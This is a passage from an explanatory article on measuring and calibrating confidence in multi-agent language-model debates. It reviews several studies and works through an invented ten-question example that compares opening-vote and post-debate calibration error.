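The paper's own method, CAGE-CAL, also considers how the agents came to agree, including which agents could read which others. Its AUROC was 14 points higher than that of a competing method, DiscoUQ-LLM, on MMLU-Pro and 25 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Asking a language model to estimate the group's confidence worked poorly, with an ECE between 22.5 and 23.8 points, and adding a description of the communication pattern to the prompt barely helped.

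Correcting confidence before agents share it might also improve the debate. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that when two agents disagreed, their raw confidence often didn't show which had more knowledge. But removing the correction didn't consistently lower accuracy, and sometimes raised it slightly. Platt scaling was fairly dependable, while replacing each score with the accuracy of similar past answers was less so.

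*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training agents to state accurate confidence and to take other agents' confidence into account. Each agent gives its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 along with its answer. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good outputs. The reward has one part for correct answers and another for calibration. Both parts are needed, because an agent that is usually wrong could still be perfectly calibrated by stating low confidence.

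### Token probabilities and "The Confident Liar"

Token probabilities are another possible measure of an agent's confidence, and they don't require the agent to state how confident it is. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested whether these probabilities reflect the quality of an agent's reasoning in a debate.

Keramati and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini debate how to grade student essays. The Constructor argued for a range of scores, and the Auditor looked for faults in the argument. Neither was allowed to give a final grade. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, scored each argument from 1 to 3 for following instructions, for justifying its claims and for citing evidence. It also flagged critical failures such as invented evidence. Keramati and colleagues then compared GPT-5-mini's scores with the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini had assigned to its tokens.

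| | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between token probabilities and judge scores | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| AUROC for detecting critical failures | 0.804 | 0.634 |

More confident text tended to get higher scores, but the relationship was modest for the Constructor and weak for the Auditor. Token probabilities detected critical failures fairly well in the Constructor's arguments. Keramati and colleagues suggest that supportive reasoning follows a more predictable path, while a critic can choose from many objections. Through most of the response, the Auditor's token probabilities were about 0.05 lower than the Constructor's.

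Both agents' probabilities started high, fell sharply within the first 50 tokens, and then stayed fairly level. They varied widely again after about 550 tokens. An average over the whole response hides these changes, so Keramati and colleagues calculated many measures from different parts of the text.

The study reports the strongest correlation for each combination of agent and quality. Choosing the best of many measures makes a relationship look stronger than it would on new essays. The larger limitation is that the judge's scores aren't correct answers. The experiment covers only essay grading and doesn't test whether the final grades were right. Tests on mathematics and factual questions were planned, but the study includes no results from them. The study therefore suggests that token probabilities can help find bad arguments, but it can't show whether a confident debater is usually right.

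*UMAS* (2026) tested 14 measures of uncertainty against correct answers on four tasks, using debates among copies of Llama 4 Scout. One simple measure, based on the probability of the whole response, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.0 points on a set of algebra problems but 36.1 on a programming test. The paper's own measure, also called UMAS, did better on average, with an ECE of 8.8 points compared with 17.4, but it was also much worse at programming than at the other tasks. A measure that is well calibrated on one kind of question therefore needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it for another kind.

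### Does resistance to persuasion show knowledge?

Du and colleagues noticed that agents were hard to persuade when many copies of the model gave the same answer, and easy to persuade when the copies disagreed. They suggested using "ease of persuasion" to measure how confident a model is in a fact. This is attractive because it relies on an agent's behavior rather than its stated confidence.

Later results support only a weak version of the idea. In Hao, Wu and colleagues' tests, 24.4% of right agents switched to a wrong answer after seeing their peers' answers, compared with 33.1% of wrong agents with a right peer that switched to the right one. So right agents did hold firm more often. But suppose an agent has an even chance of being right at first. If it then keeps its answer, its chance of being right rises only to

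0.756 / (0.756 + 0.669) = 53%

The true figure would be somewhat higher, because wrong agents also switch to other wrong answers, which this calculation leaves out.

Models also differ too much in how readily they change their answers for a refusal to change to mean the same thing in every model. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on GSM-Hard, Ministral gave up right answers ten times as often as Qwen did. To interpret an agent's refusal to change its answer, we would have to compare it with how often the same model refuses on similar questions.

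An agent can also be hard to persuade without knowing the answer. The models in Qian's experiments rarely changed their answers to political questions that have no correct answer. A model that has learned a common myth may defend it as firmly as a fact, and the copies will all agree with it. Du and colleagues' observation was about confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong. If they are right that agents are hard to persuade mainly when the copies agree, a tester can count how many agree in round 0 instead of trying to persuade them, which takes less compute.

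### A calibration check on ten questions

A tester can compare the split of the opening vote with that of the final vote as follows:

1. Save every agent's answer from round 0.
2. Use questions with known answers. For the opening vote and again for the final vote, take the share of agents behind the winning answer as the confidence, and calculate accuracy and ECE.
3. Count the questions on which all the agents gave the same wrong answer, at both stages.
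4. If the debate is more accurate, keep its answers. Take the confidence from whichever stage has the lower ECE. If that is the opening stage, use the share of opening votes for the debate's final answer.
5. Calculate the ECE of this combination too, on separate questions if possible.

Suppose five agents answer the ten questions below. The results are invented.

| Question | Opening winner | Answer after debate |
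|---|---|---|
| Chemical symbol for gold | Au, 5 votes | Au, 5 votes |
| Number of sides of a heptagon | Seven, 5 votes | Seven, 5 votes |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | George Eliot, 5 votes | George Eliot, 5 votes |
| Capital of Australia | Canberra, 4 votes | Canberra, 5 votes |
| Hottest planet | Venus, 4 votes | Venus, 5 votes |
| Largest desert | Sahara, 4 votes (wrong) | Sahara, 5 votes (wrong) |
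| Capital of Turkey | Ankara, 3 votes | Ankara, 5 votes |
| Year of the Treaty of Sèvres | 1920, 3 votes | 1920, 5 votes |
| First person to reach the South Pole | Scott, 3 votes (wrong) | Scott, 5 votes (wrong) |
| Leap years from 1896 to 1912 | Five, 3 votes (wrong) | Four, 4 votes |

The largest desert is Antarctica, and Amundsen reached the South Pole before Scott. On the last question, the other two agents gave the right answer in round 0 and then persuaded two more.

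The opening vote got seven questions right. Its calibration error is:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 0 points | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 13.3 points | 4 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 10 points | 4 |

This adds up to an ECE of 8 points. After the debate, nine answers are unanimous and seven of those are right, a gap of 22.2 points that adds 20 to the ECE. The leap-year answer is right with 80% confidence, which adds another 2, for a total of 22.

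The last option is to keep the debate's answers but use each answer's share of the round 0 votes as its confidence. Nine answers keep their original confidence. The leap-year answer gets 40%, because two of the five agents gave it in round 0. Its gap of 60 points adds 6 to the ECE. The 80% group still adds 4, and the 60% group, now with two of three right, adds 2.

| Answer from | Confidence from | Right | ECE | Wrong with 100% confidence |
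|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening vote | Opening vote | 7 | 8 points | 0 |
| Debate | Final vote | 8 | 22 points | 2 |
| Debate | Opening vote | 8 | 12 points | 0 |

The debate produced one more right answer, but its final vote gives full confidence to the Sahara and to Scott. If the opening votes are used as the confidence instead, the user keeps the extra right answer and can see that the models first disagreed about those two. However, this gives too little confidence to the leap-year answer, which a good argument had improved. If a real test shows many such cases, the tester can convert the opening vote shares into better estimates with one of the methods above.

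A real test needs hundreds of questions, because the ECE is unreliable when the groups of answers are small. If a group has four answers with 60% confidence, its accuracy can be 50% or 75% but not 60%, so even a perfectly calibrated group would show a gap between confidence and accuracy. The test should also include questions based on misconceptions. If all five agents had named the Sahara in round 0, the opening vote would have given it 100% confidence too, and the error could have been found only by checking the answer key.

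For a biography, the tester can treat each claim as a question and use the share of opening texts that contain it as the confidence in that claim. A person or program then checks every claim against sources, including claims that appear in only one text. The tester should separately count the claims that no source confirms, instead of leaving them out of the score, because they may include the invented prizes that both biography tests could miss.
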